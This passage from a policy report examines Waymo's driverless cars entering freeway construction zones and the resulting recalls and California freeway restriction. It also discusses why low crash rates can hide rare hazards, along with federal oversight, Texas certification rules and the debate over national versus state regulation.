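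As far as the public record shows, nothing was wrong with these cars' brakes or steering. The safety argument failed at its first premise, which is that the vehicle detects when it should not continue. An emergency stop only helps if the software triggers it. The remote agents also couldn't help if the car didn't send them a question, which is the danger Koopman warned about.

Waymo told NHTSA that in the spring incidents its software sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In the second case, a car might detect the cones but still drive between them to avoid a hazard it ranked as worse, a problem that a better camera would not fix.

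The recall of Waymo cars over driving into floodwater shows a similar gap between detecting a hazard and stopping for it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a car on a higher-speed road "may slow but not stop" after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross.

The June software update improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made a car slow down when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down is sensible because a possible construction zone can justify it even when it would not justify stopping in a freeway lane. With firm braking, a car needs about 84 meters to stop from 65 miles per hour, compared with about 12 meters from 25. But the car still has to detect a possible construction zone before it slows down, and eleven more entries followed from October.

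Software can easily tell from a map whether a road is a freeway, so barring the cars from freeways is simpler than relying on them to identify cones from whatever their sensors pick up that night. But the ban also covers the many miles of freeway with no construction. Passengers have to take slower routes through city streets, where cars meet far more pedestrians and cyclists, so the ban may not reduce injuries overall. It does protect road workers, who have little chance of avoiding a car at full speed.

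Waymo also suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets and began a second recall, of about 4,500 cars. It continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The California restriction was still in force in late November. Before the restriction can be lifted, Waymo has to show the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

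In a recall, the company designs the remedy and returns its cars to the road when it considers them ready, and regulators step in again if the remedy fails. The restriction instead puts the burden of proof on the company, whose cars must stay off the freeway until the department is satisfied. This stricter approach was reasonable because one remedy had already failed.

### What low crash rates leave out

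Waymo's cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's own analysis, reported in Fortune. That analysis comes from an interested party, but a separate analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that crashes per million miles are falling, although crashes in Los Angeles tripled last year because Waymo put more cars on the road.

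None of this conflicts with the freeway restriction. The 2026 incidents in the table total 24 entries into construction zones, and Waymo reported no injuries or collisions in the ones that led to the restriction. If each entry had a 1 percent chance of injuring a worker, there would still be about a 79 percent chance of no injuries in all 24, so the absence of injuries would be weak evidence that such entries are safe.

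An average can also hide danger in situations that make up little of the driving. If a car is much safer than a human on ordinary streets but much less safe in freeway construction zones, its overall safety record may still look excellent because it spends so little time in those zones. The department has to examine such situations separately, as would anyone judging whether road workers are safer with or without driverless cars.

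Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. In the United States, roughly 1.2 people die in crashes for every 100 million miles people drive, or about three in 270 million miles, so a few deaths more or fewer could easily be due to chance.

Crash rates also leave out the harm from blocked streets, including the ambulance delay during the San Francisco blackout. A company can truthfully report far fewer injuries than human drivers cause while its cars repeatedly obstruct emergency services. California's immobilization reports are useful because they measure part of what injury rates leave out.

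### Federal oversight and Texas

The states regulate driving, while NHTSA mostly acts on vehicle safety after something has gone wrong, through investigations and recalls. Several of its open investigations concern Waymo, according to Infobae, and cover traffic violations, unexpected road blockages, and how the cars respond to emergency vehicles and school buses. In Austin, the agency began investigating Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch, the Los Angeles Times reported.

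In December 2024, NHTSA proposed a voluntary national program called AV STEP. Independent assessors would review participating companies' safety cases and safety management, and the program would treat operations that rely on a human fallback separately from those that don't. But a company with a weak safety case would have little reason to join.

Texas, where many of the cases in this report took place, relies more than California on companies' own certification. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs state authorization to carry passengers or freight commercially with no driver on board. It must certify, among other things, that its vehicles can reach an MRC if the ADS fails. Unlike California's rules, the law does not require staged test mileage. A company can start sooner, but the state has less evidence in advance that the certification is true.

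The certification also would not have helped with the worst incidents in Austin. The robotaxi that reportedly blocked an ambulance had stopped, and the car that passed the school bus had no failure that would have required an MRC.

### The case against a patchwork of state rules

Companies that operate in several states prefer one national standard. Their argument is strongest for trucks. A driverless truck going from Texas to California also crosses New Mexico and Arizona, and each state can set its own permit rules, reporting requirements and definitions. California requires 100,000 test miles on its own roads at each of the two stages. If ten states did the same, a trucking company would have to drive two million test miles, and much of that testing would repeat what it had already shown elsewhere.

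Different definitions also make the data harder to compare. If one state counts every stop above two minutes and another counts only the cars that someone had to retrieve, nobody can tell from those counts which fleet gets stuck more often.

California has accommodated some of this. It accepts most of a truck's test miles from other states, and it rewrote its definitions of remote drivers and assistants to match SAE's after the industry objected to the earlier draft. It uses the federal report for crashes, but if NHTSA withdraws its reporting order, companies in California must keep filing under the June 2025 version.

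California's freeway restriction applied only within the state, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, where the first of the year's recorded entries had happened. Other states benefited because California's regulator had the power to act quickly and used it. A single national standard would be better for companies, and probably for road workers too, if it came with the same power. If Congress overrode the state rules before creating such a standard, nobody could order a restriction like California's.
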